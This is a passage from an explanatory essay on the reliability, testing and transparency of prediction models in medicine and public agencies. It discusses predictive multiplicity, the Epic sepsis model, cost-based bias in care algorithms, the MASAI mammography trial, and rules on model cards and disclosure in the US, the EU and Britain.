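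A stricter rule for abstaining leaves more cases for a person to decide. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that if an agency abstains whenever any competing model disagrees, the share of cases it refers equals the ambiguity. On the COMPAS data, that would be 44%. These would tend to be borderline cases, which people may also find hard. Referral helps only if the reviewer has information that the models lack, as staff at the Allegheny County hotline probably did.

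For some decisions, Marx and colleagues suggest giving people with conflicting predictions the benefit of the doubt, which takes fewer resources. A fraud team, for example, could investigate only claims that every model flags. This rule is harder to apply in medicine, where it may be unclear whether being admitted to hospital or sent home is the favourable result.

Researchers have also tried to make the models agree. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tested a procedure called Reconcile, which finds a group of people for whom two models give different risks and compares their predictions with what happened to that group. For example, if one model gives 300 patients a 20% risk of illness, the other gives them 40%, and 38% fall ill, the procedure corrects the first model. As these corrections were repeated, the models' predictions quickly became almost identical.

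*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) combines a similar step with two others and then converts the result into a single readable model. One of the other steps corrects outliers, people whose recorded outcome none of the good models can predict. This makes sense if the record is wrong, but if it is right, the outlier may be a patient with an unusual illness, and "correcting" the outcome would remove the evidence that such patients exist. Reconciling the models can also hide uncertainty, because a doctor who sees only the final model can't tell that good models disagreed about the patient.

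Creel and Hellman propose the opposite remedy, adding randomness. In their example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are well qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer picks one of the two at random, Juan and Alice each have a chance with about half the employers, and no employer loses any accuracy.

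This works because there are many employers. Drawing lots would be a poor way to decide whether someone qualifies for a disability benefit, since the law entitles everyone who meets the conditions. A lottery is easier to defend when a city has 50 flats and 400 equally needy households. Black and colleagues distinguish such a lottery from an arbitrary choice, because someone has to decide to hold it and can give reasons. A random seed that nobody thought about also leaves the outcome to chance, but without anyone having decided on that for a reason.

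None of these remedies helps a claimant find out what happened in her own case. For that, the agency has to keep the exact input, the model version, the settings and the output. If it uses a hosted language model, it also needs a contract that fixes the version and requires notice before the provider retires it. Even then, a rerun may not match the original unless the provider uses software like that of Thinking Machines, so the agency should store the original answer rather than rely on regenerating it. If the claimant appeals, the agency can run her case 20 more times. If six of those runs give a different result, she has a strong argument that a person should make a new decision on the claim.

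## Whether a well-tested model needs to be understood

An agency that runs a claimant's case 20 times learns how stable the model's answer is without learning how the model works. Some philosophers think that good enough testing makes understanding unnecessary, at least in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without being sure why it helps. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge opaque models by the same standard. Written out, the reasoning is:

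1. Doctors are right to use some treatments whose workings nobody understands.
2. What justifies those treatments is evidence from tests that they help patients.
3. Researchers can test an opaque model in the same way.
4. Doctors may therefore use an opaque model that has passed such tests.

London added that choosing a readable but less accurate model means that some patients get a wrong diagnosis. Unless there is evidence of a compensating benefit, London argued, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote the phrase to dispute it, but accept that the comparison with drugs is a strong reply to anyone who wants to ban opaque models outright.

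Doctors have also trusted convincing explanations that turned out to be wrong. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked just as well.

### What counts as reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar view, called computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a model's result if the model is a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence for this, taken from earlier work on computer simulations:

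- Verification and validation, in which developers compare the model's output with known solutions and with real data.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects something real or only the model's simplifying assumptions.
- The record of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- The judgement of experts in the field.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods can't replace this evidence. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. This objection applies to a heat map, but not to a points score that a nurse can add up without a second program.

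Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that Durán and Jongsma say reliability does not require transparency, but elsewhere call transparency necessary for establishing reliability. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, objects that the four sources have no thresholds. A hospital could not tell from the list whether an AUC of 0.75 at two other hospitals was good enough.

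Durán and Jongsma do not claim that a reliable result settles what to do. Suppose a model correctly finds that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are putting safety first, and the model's accuracy, however high, cannot establish which of them is right.

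### Why a model may not travel as well as a drug

The comparison with aspirin is weakest where it assumes that a good test result will hold elsewhere. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. If x stands for the recorded facts about a patient and y for the outcome, the data follow a joint probability that has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

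P(x), how common each kind of patient is, can change, and so can P(y | x), the chance of the outcome for a patient of that kind.

When a hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating older people, its model has to score cases unlike those it learned from. Grote describes a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many photographs too bad for the model to grade.

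A change in P(y | x) is harder to notice because the patients look the same as before. In an example from Véliz and colleagues, a toxic factory makes severe cancer more common in one postcode, and a model learns to treat unclear scans from that postcode as serious. Five years later the factory has closed. Suppose the true risk for such scans has fallen from 40% to 10%, but the model still reports 40% and the hospital operates whenever the reported risk is above 25%. Surgeons would operate on nine patients who did not need surgery for every one who did. The hospital might never find out, since a patient who recovers from unnecessary surgery looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial can reveal such overtreatment.

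If the model had been readable, a local doctor who knew that the factory had closed could have seen the postcode among the inputs and removed it the same day.

Drugs are less vulnerable to these changes. An aspirin tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, and human biology changes slowly. But a model's inputs depend partly on the hospital's machines, its record-keeping and its doctors' habits in ordering tests. Grote says that researchers often expect the results of a drug trial to hold elsewhere if it included all the relevant groups of patients, though philosophers dispute even that. A model can fail at another hospital in the same city. Véliz and colleagues add that many models change as they receive new data, while aspirin always works the same way.

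The usual check is external validation, testing a finished model on people and sites whose data were not used to build it. A good result is evidence that the model can work in a new setting, but it covers only the places and years tested.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, the company behind the Deterioration Index, also sells a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals use it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known outside test of the first version in 2021. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

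| | Result at Michigan |
|---|---|
| AUC (Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83) | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | 33% |
| Specificity | 83% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 12% |
| Share of all stays with an alert | 18% |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Of the patients it caught, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics, and an alert could have helped these patients most.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Some of this variation comes from how researchers count cases. The software scores each patient repeatedly, and a study that uses only the highest score of the stay may credit the model with a warning that came after treatment had begun. The pattern extended beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and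 Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five Epic models, including the Deterioration Index, and found that performance varied greatly and was lower than Epic had reported.

By London's standard, hospitals went wrong by installing the model before anyone independent had tested it. Outsiders were able to test it even though Epic kept the formula secret. Complexity was not to blame. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the first version was a regression with fixed weights, which is one of the simplest kinds of model.

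Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays in four large health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This version is harder to interpret than the first, but its AUCs are much better than Michigan's, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the hospitals and methods differ. It produced many alerts, most of which were still false, and its performance still varied considerably between sites.

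Training the model locally reduces dataset shift but makes other hospitals' tests less useful, because two hospitals with "the Epic Sepsis Model" now have two different sets of trees. The study recommends that each hospital run its own test.

### When the test uses the wrong outcome

A model can pass an accuracy test and still do harm if the test measures the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), gives an example. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The researchers compared the algorithm's scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large hospital with the patients' later health.

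Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients who scored high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

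The researchers found this out using the scores, an independent measure of health and the knowledge that the model was predicting cost. They did not have to look inside the model, and doing so might not have helped, since a large weight on last year's medical bills would have looked sensible. When they worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of cost and illness instead, the bias fell by 84%.

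The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a hospital that checked only its accuracy would have approved it. The word "benefit" in London's argument is therefore very important, because testing a model against the developer's own target is a weak substitute for testing whether the right people get help.

Defenders of opaque models can also argue that the asthma rule for Caruana's pneumonia patients made accurate predictions but was the wrong basis for admissions. A trial that let the network decide admissions would probably have exposed the problem, but only after some patients with asthma had gone home untreated. Someone found the problem by looking at a graph, without hurting anyone. That is a good reason to inspect a model before a trial, even if the trial's results determine whether the model is used.

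Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares relying on opaque AI with obeying a hurricane warning from a forecaster whose reasoning we cannot follow. Ross thinks this is often reasonable, but says decisions such as hiring, loans and parole need special attention because an opaque model may judge people by race indirectly, through facts such as their postcode. The Obermeyer study is encouraging because it found unfairness without examining the model's inner workings. But it required a research team with access to thousands of medical records, which a single patient does not have.

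### The mammography trial

The strongest case for the reliability view is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI first estimated the risk from each mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

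Early results showed that the AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. To test whether the women were as safe, the researchers used the rate of interval cancers as the main outcome. These are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years. The table combines results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) with counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

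| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that the AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so it passed. ecancer reports this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, which is too strong. The interval includes 1, so there may be no reduction, or even a small increase.

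Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the fall should have been much closer to 76. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing and would have been caught at the next screening, and some may never have become dangerous. Véliz's worry about overtreatment is therefore unresolved even in this trial. The next screening round will help resolve it, because a programme that finds cancers earlier should find fewer of them later. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says studies of future rounds are needed.

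The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and it did not record race or ethnicity. It also tested the AI together with radiologists, at least one of whom read every image and could judge any marked area for themselves. But nobody could explain in medical terms why the AI had rated a particular woman's mammogram as low-risk and so given it a single reader. The trial is good evidence that assigning readers this way, without an explanation, did not make the women less safe.

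Other trials are testing different uses of AI in breast screening. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a study of women whose mammograms looked clear but whom AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who also had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This is evidence that acting on the AI's rating can help, though it does not compare the AI with other ways of choosing women for a scan. England is starting a much larger trial, EDITH, which will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported that it had begun recruiting by early December.

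### How many systems have evidence like this

Very few AI tools used in medicine have been tested in a randomised trial. Ryan Han and colleagues looked for randomised trials of AI in clinical practice published between 2018 and late 2023, and found 86. By then the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised almost 700 medical devices that use AI, and that figure leaves out many models built into records software. The exact share is unclear, because some trials tested products not on the American list and some products had several trials, but most of the devices cannot have had one.

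Health systems commonly install sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, according to the study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Many models have not had even an outside accuracy test, which costs much less than a trial.

Trials are even rarer in public agencies, but one was run in Colorado. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomly varied whether child-protection workers there could see a risk score. They reported in *Better Together?* (2025) that children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when workers had the score. DWP's comparison of its fraud model with random selection is weaker evidence because it depends on staff decisions. EFF's list of WISeR records mentions no accuracy tests.

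London's argument therefore sets a demanding standard. It would allow the use of the AI in MASAI, but it doesn't support a hospital or agency buying an opaque model based on the supplier's AUC.

### What a trial leaves out

Grote also objects that a doctor has to decide about one patient, and she cannot learn from a trial's average result when to overrule the model. This objection would apply even if the model worked equally well everywhere. The decision is hardest with rare diseases, which a trial may hardly have included. If the doctor and the model are about equally good, as with two readers of a mammogram, she can at least form her own opinion first. If the model predicts kidney failure from hundreds of facts and is far better at it than she is, she may have no basis for disagreeing, and Grote worries that her role shrinks to following its predictions.

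Grote therefore prefers models with some readable structure, but concedes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. The main example is a mammogram network of the kind Rudin proposes, trained partly on areas that radiologists have marked. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91, and Grote acknowledges that nobody had yet shown that it reduces doctors' mistakes. On present evidence, a woman choosing between the two kinds of AI would have good reason to prefer the opaque one used in MASAI.

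Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that a less accurate but readable model can be better for patients, because the benefit depends on what doctors do with the output. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which experts ignore a model that has worked well for them, especially if it seems opaque. Suppose an opaque model flags 90 of 100 patients with sepsis in time, and a readable one flags 80. If doctors act on 60% of the opaque model's correct alerts and 90% of the readable one's, 54 patients get early treatment with the opaque model and 72 with the readable one.

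The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends on doctors responding better to readable models than to opaque ones, and experiments on users provide little evidence that people do. In the study of New York flats, for example, seeing the model's weights did not make people follow its predictions more closely. Doctors may behave differently, and their responses could vary between hospitals.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard are right that accuracy alone does not prove benefit, but London agrees and asks for trials that measure patients' health. Such trials already account for doctors who ignore alerts or trust them too much, because they count those doctors' patients in the results. The dispute matters most when there is no such trial and a hospital has to choose between an opaque model and a readable one with only accuracy figures for each. A small lead in accuracy is then a poor reason to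 choose the opaque model, because doctors' reactions could easily cancel it out and staff could at least inspect the readable model for errors like the asthma rule.

### Which decisions can rest on testing

Testing a model can replace understanding it only if the correct answer eventually becomes known and the person affected mainly wants the best result. Cancer screening meets both conditions fairly well. Most dangerous cancers become apparent within a few years, and a woman about to have a mammogram has every reason to want the screening method that misses the fewest.

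| Decision | Can a test establish that the model helps? | What else do people need? |
|---|---|---|
| How many radiologists read a mammogram | Yes, by counting later cancers | Monitoring for changes in machines or software |
| Which ward patients get a sepsis alert | Yes, but each hospital needs its own test | A way for doctors to tell when an alert is wrong |
| Who gets extra nursing care | Only with a good measure of need | A stated and defensible target |
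| Whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit | Only against careful human decisions | Reasons that the claimant can contest |

Public decisions often fail the first condition. If a parole board keeps someone in prison, nobody learns whether he would have reoffended. Eligibility for a benefit is a legal question, so no later event can settle it in the way that finding a tumour can settle a cancer prediction. An agency can work around this by having experienced officials decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's output, then comparing their decisions with the model's. This test is only as reliable as the officials' judgement, but it is far better than checking the model against the hurried decisions it was trained on.

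Public decisions also tend to fail the second condition. If a model was right about 98% of claims in such a test, it would get 2,000 out of 100,000 wrong, and a claimant who is refused cannot tell from the 98% whether her claim is one of them. A patient can reasonably accept a small risk of error in return for better care on average, but a claimant who meets the eligibility requirements is entitled to the money whatever the average. To prove that she meets them, she needs to know which requirement the agency thinks she failed.

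## Disclosure, documentation and outside inspection

Calls for "transparency" can mean disclosing a model's test results, its use in a decision, or its code, so it helps to separate these disclosures. A hospital needs to see test results to insist on well-tested models. A claimant can question a model's part in the refusal of her claim only if she knows that one was used.

| What the organisation discloses | Main audience | What the audience can do with it |
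|---|---|---|
| That it uses AI in a decision | Patients and claimants | Ask how the AI affected their case, or ask for a person to look again |
| How the developers built and tested the model | Hospitals and agencies that buy it | Judge whether it suits their own patients or claimants |
| The code, the weights or the training data | Inspectors and researchers | Run tests that the developers did not run or report |
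| Results in use, such as error rates, delays and successful appeals | Managers, parliaments and journalists | See whether the system works and who bears the cost of its mistakes |

Documentation of a model cannot replace disclosure of its effects. The University of California San Francisco had a model that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, so that staff could book a second patient into the same slot. Poor and marginalised patients were double-booked more often than others, according to a letter from the California Department of Justice to the federal government (2026). An accurate and fully documented model could have the same effect, and detecting it requires comparing how often different groups of patients are double-booked.

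### The case for showing everything to inspectors only

de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, starts from the position that the public should see everything, from the training data to the final decisions, and then considers four objections.

Disclosing training data can compromise privacy, because the data may contain medical or financial records. Removing names may not be enough, since a date of birth, a postcode and a rare disease can together identify someone.

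The second objection to disclosure is that people will game the model. De Laat contrasts prediction models with websites that rank hotels. A hotel that learns that cleanliness counts will clean its rooms, which is what guests want. The inputs of a prediction model are often only indicators of something else. Suppose a fraud model flags claimants who opened their bank account in the past month. A fraudster who learns this can avoid the flag by waiting two months before filing a claim. The objection is therefore strong when people can change an input without changing what the agency cares about. It is much weaker for benefit eligibility rules, which the law normally makes public anyway.

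The third objection is that companies could lose their competitive edge through disclosure. Tax offices and police forces have no such edge, and de Laat finds it surprising that they also keep their models secret.

Researchers can feed altered cases to a complex model and learn a lot from it even when they cannot read it, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their COVID-19 networks. The last objection, that people would understand little of a complex model even if they could see it, is true of most claimants but not of these researchers.

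De Laat concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should see everything. These might be branches of government, expert panels or independent organisations. De Laat also wants developers to prefer models that people can interpret, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

Objections to disclosure mostly concern data, code and weights, so they give an agency almost no reason to hide that it uses a model, what the model is for or how often it is wrong. The agency could publish those facts and still reserve the code for inspectors. Everyone else would then have to trust the inspectors, who may depend on the government they inspect or have too few staff. An inspectorate with five specialists, for example, would have to choose which models to examine. Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors in research on civil war because the researchers had shared their code with anyone who wanted it.

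### Model cards and research checklists

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a model, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card lists who built the model, what it should and should not be used for, and which data were used to train and test it. It also gives the model's accuracy separately for different groups of people.

The last item matters because an overall figure can hide poor results for a smaller group. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and a model finds 800 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. If 900 of the 1,000 belong to a majority group and the model finds 756 of them, its sensitivity is 84% for that group but only 44% for the other 100 people.

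A model card can expose a bad design choice. If a card for the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had listed "target: cost of care", a buyer might have asked why the developer chose that target. But the performance figures on a card are whatever the developer measured. A card for Epic's first sepsis model could have honestly reported the company's figures and still misled the hospital in Michigan, where the model did much worse.

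Developers also tend to leave out information that could reflect badly on their models. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About three-quarters had a section on training, but fewer than one in five had a section on limitations or on evaluation.

Research has its own reporting checklists. TRIPOD+AI lists 27 items that a study of a clinical prediction model should report. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials, including the version of the algorithm and how staff dealt with poor-quality inputs. TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, lists what studies of language models should report, including the exact model and the prompts.

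Adherence to reporting guidelines varies widely. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) examined 152 studies of machine-learning prediction models and found that the median study reported 39% of the items in an earlier version of TRIPOD. Martindale and colleagues (2024) examined 65 randomised trials of AI and found median adherence of 90% to CONSORT-AI, but the trials often did not report the version of the algorithm or whether others could access it. A hospital needs the version to know whether the product on sale is the one that was tested. Only three of the 52 journals that published the trials endorsed or required CONSORT-AI.

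Lu, Morse and colleagues (2022) merged 15 reporting guidelines into one list of 220 items and compared it with Epic's documentation for 12 of its models already used in hospitals. The documentation contained fewer than half of the items that applied. It may be unreasonable to expect a supplier to satisfy 15 guidelines at once, but the gaps included basic matters, and half or fewer of the documents covered the models' usefulness, reliability or fairness.

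A checklist records whether a study reported something but doesn't assess its quality. A team could report every item and still have tested its model on only 40 patients, although readers would at least know the sample size.

### The American rule on health records, 2025 to 2026

The United States went furthest in requiring model cards for hospital software, then reversed its position. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, runs a voluntary certification scheme for electronic health records. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so a condition of certification affects nearly every hospital.

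ONC added such a condition in a rule called HTI-1, which it published in January 2024. It covered tools that learn relationships from example data and use them to support decisions, such as a sepsis alert. From January 2025, certified software that offered such a tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". As Nonalgorithmic summarises them, they included:

- who had built the tool and who had paid for it
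- its intended use, the patients it was for and its known risks
- the data it had learned from
- how the developer had validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

Developers also had to manage the risks of their own predictive tools, but they did not have to publish a formula or meet an accuracy standard. ONC expected hospitals to use the information to choose better models, and estimated that this could save up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone.

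A second rule, HTI-5, removes the attributes and the duty to manage risks. ONC released it on 26 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The rule cuts 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven. The earlier proposal had 34 cuts, according to California's letter, so ONC abandoned about 20 of them but still removed model cards.

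ONC set out its reasons in the proposal, which appeared in the Federal Register (2025):

1. Most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to use the attributes during care, and no public evidence showed that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one.
2. ONC had found no evidence of the benefits it had predicted, such as hospitals dropping a poor model or testing one on their own patients.
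3. The duty fell on certified developers but not on the many other companies that sell similar tools.
4. Developers called the requirements burdensome and said that they held back innovation.

The proposal also cited President Trump's order to review measures linked to his predecessor's AI policy. According to Nonalgorithmic, the final rule adds that the safety of algorithms falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination.

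The widely quoted saving of $1.55 billion is the estimate for all of HTI-5, not the cost of the model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Much of the rule concerns older technical standards.

The evidence that nobody read the cards is thin. For its point about clinicians' time, ONC relied on a letter from the EHR Association, whose members had to produce the cards. The proposal came out less than a year after the cards reached users. Hospitals or suppliers would normally keep the records of who opened a card, so there would probably be no public evidence even if people were reading them. ONC's second reason is harder to dismiss. If the rule was supposed to save billions, there should be an identifiable hospital that chose differently because of it.

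Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some argued the cards' real readers were the hospital teams responsible for buying software, governing its use and keeping patients safe. This is a good objection to counting only readers at the bedside, because a committee might read a card once, before the hospital switches on a tool that goes on to score 50,000 patients. It does not fully answer ONC, which had also looked for administrators and found no public evidence that they read the cards either.

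California had some evidence that hospitals needed more information. After its attorney general began an inquiry in 2022, many hospitals said they relied on suppliers' assurances that tools were unbiased and generally knew little about how the tools were built. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important. But the respondents belonged to a group that promotes responsible AI, and their ratings don't show that they would use the information. California's better argument is that if providers find the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them.

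Research on what people want from such a card supports this. For *Integrating Predictive Models Into Care*, researchers showed a prototype label to 46 clinicians and other staff at an academic medical centre. The participants wanted to know who had developed the model, who used it, what methods the developers had chosen, and whether anyone had reviewed it, which is a much shorter list than 31 attributes.

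In June 2026, four months before the final rule, health department leaders said that the health sector also wanted more support in governing and evaluating AI tools, as Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*.

Under HTI-5, suppliers no longer have to list the inputs their decision tools use, but hospitals still have duties under the rule against discrimination. They must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use inputs such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk that patients suffer discrimination as a result.

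Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts. A large university hospital can probably do that, but a rural hospital with 25 beds has little bargaining power with Epic. Suppliers may also continue disclosing the attributes voluntarily. Epic (2025) describes tools that let health systems test its models on their own data. For a hospital with a statistician, such testing is more useful than any model card, because it would have revealed the sepsis model's weakness directly.

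### Europe's postponed duties

Like de Laat's approach, the EU's AI Act provides different information to different audiences. The supplier of a high-risk system must write detailed technical documentation and build the system to log its own operation. The organisation that uses the system gets instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks. Regulators can demand the documentation and training data, and also the source code if documents and tests have not settled whether the system complies. The public gets a summary in a database. People must also be told when a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses helped to make a decision about them.

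None of this applies yet to the systems discussed here. It was postponed to December 2027 for listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, there will be no results by which to judge Europe's detailed plan.

### What the FDA asks for

In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers of AI devices describe the model, its data and its performance in the labelling, and included a sample model card. Draft guidance is not binding, and companies have published little so far. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 points. The average score was 3.3, and more than half the summaries gave no measure of performance. The FDA's reviewers may have seen much more. In effect, the United States already has a system in which only inspectors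 get access, and hospitals have to trust that the reviewers asked the right questions.

Software that supports a doctor's decision can fall outside these device rules. To do so, it must meet several conditions, including that it does not analyse medical images and that the doctor can independently review the basis of its recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance and no longer intends to enforce the device rules merely because a program offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate.

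The independent review condition gives suppliers a commercial reason to explain their products. It also relies on doctors to catch mistakes by reading the explanation, and the heat map experiments suggest they often would not. Under HTI-5, a predictive tool inside a health record may now have neither an FDA review nor a compulsory model card.

### Britain's public register

The UK government created the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024. Departments publish a plain summary and a more technical record for each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The technical record covers the data, the role of staff and the risks.

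Departments were slow to comply. The register had only 33 records in January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. The US list of federal agencies' AI uses is far longer, but its entries can be very short and can describe tools that nobody has deployed.

A register with more entries would still leave some information undisclosed. DWP has published an official description of its model for Universal Credit advances but still withholds the number of requests the model scores. It could publish that number without revealing anything to fraudsters about which facts raise the score.

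### Telling patients

Doctors must tell patients the facts that are material to a decision about treatment. In Britain and in about half of US states, a fact is material if a reasonable patient would consider it significant. This leads to a short argument for notice:

1. Doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider significant.
2. A reasonable patient would consider it significant that AI contributed to the diagnosis.
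3. Therefore doctors must disclose it.

Surveys seem to support the second premise. In one that Platt, Nong and colleagues published in 2024, 63% of American adults said it was "very true" that they would want to know. But people give up nothing by saying yes to such a question, and they can want to know something without needing it to make a choice. Doctors do not usually tell patients which textbook or risk calculator they consulted.

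Glenn Cohen, in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), concluded that American law probably does not, in general, require clinicians to tell patients that they use AI. Joshua Hatherley, in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* (2025), rejects the moral duty as well. Hatherley warns that disclosure could harm patients by giving others a way to avoid blame. For example, if a patient has signed a form that mentions AI, the hospital may argue that she accepted the risk.

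In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, Mello, Char and Xu (2025) propose deciding case by case whether to tell patients about AI, according to how much physical harm a mistake could cause and whether the patient could act on the information. A patient can do nothing with the knowledge that software sorted the radiologist's work queue, but if she knows that a chatbot is answering her questions about chest pain, she can ask for a nurse. This approach seems better than a general notice such as "we may use AI" on the admission form. Most American hospitals now use some kind of AI, so a patient would learn nothing about her own care from such a notice.

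Texas law already requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. California requires clinical messages written by generative AI to carry a notice saying so and directions for reaching a person, unless a licensed professional has read the message first. Horowitz (2026) reports in *States are writing their own playbook* that state rules on chatbots, mental health and software that takes notes during consultations now differ widely.

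Telling patients that AI was used may make them slightly less satisfied. In a 2025 study by Duke University researchers, people shown replies to patients' messages somewhat preferred the ones AI had drafted, but were a little less satisfied when told that AI had written them. That is a poor reason not to tell patients, though a hospital that measures itself by satisfaction scores will be tempted not to.

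Benefit claimants have a stronger case than most patients for being told that a model was used in their decision. A patient can ask her doctor about a diagnosis at the next appointment, but someone who has lost a benefit may have only a few weeks to appeal, and she cannot request a model's records if she doesn't know the model exists.

### What inspectors have found

Inspection has produced clearer results than documentation. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit used its official access to check nine algorithms used by Dutch government bodies against basic requirements for matters such as data quality, security and bias. Three met all the requirements. The other six had failures ranging from weak control over how well the algorithm worked to possible bias and unauthorised access. The audit shows that inspectors can publish useful findings about a system without making the system itself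 public. However, the sample was small and the auditors chose it themselves, so the results do not show how common such faults are.

In a rare case of wider access, Rotterdam gave reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED the machine-learning model it had used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud, along with the model's code. The reporters also obtained the training data. They could then invent recipients, change one fact at a time and see how the model's score changed. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reported that being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score. The reporters had to run the model to learn this, because it combined hundreds of decision trees and used 315 inputs, and reading the code would not have been enough.

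The city had stopped using the model in 2021, after its own audit office criticised it and two years before the reporters published. Giving the auditors access therefore did more to help people on welfare at the time. The reporters' access later let those people find out what the city had counted against them.

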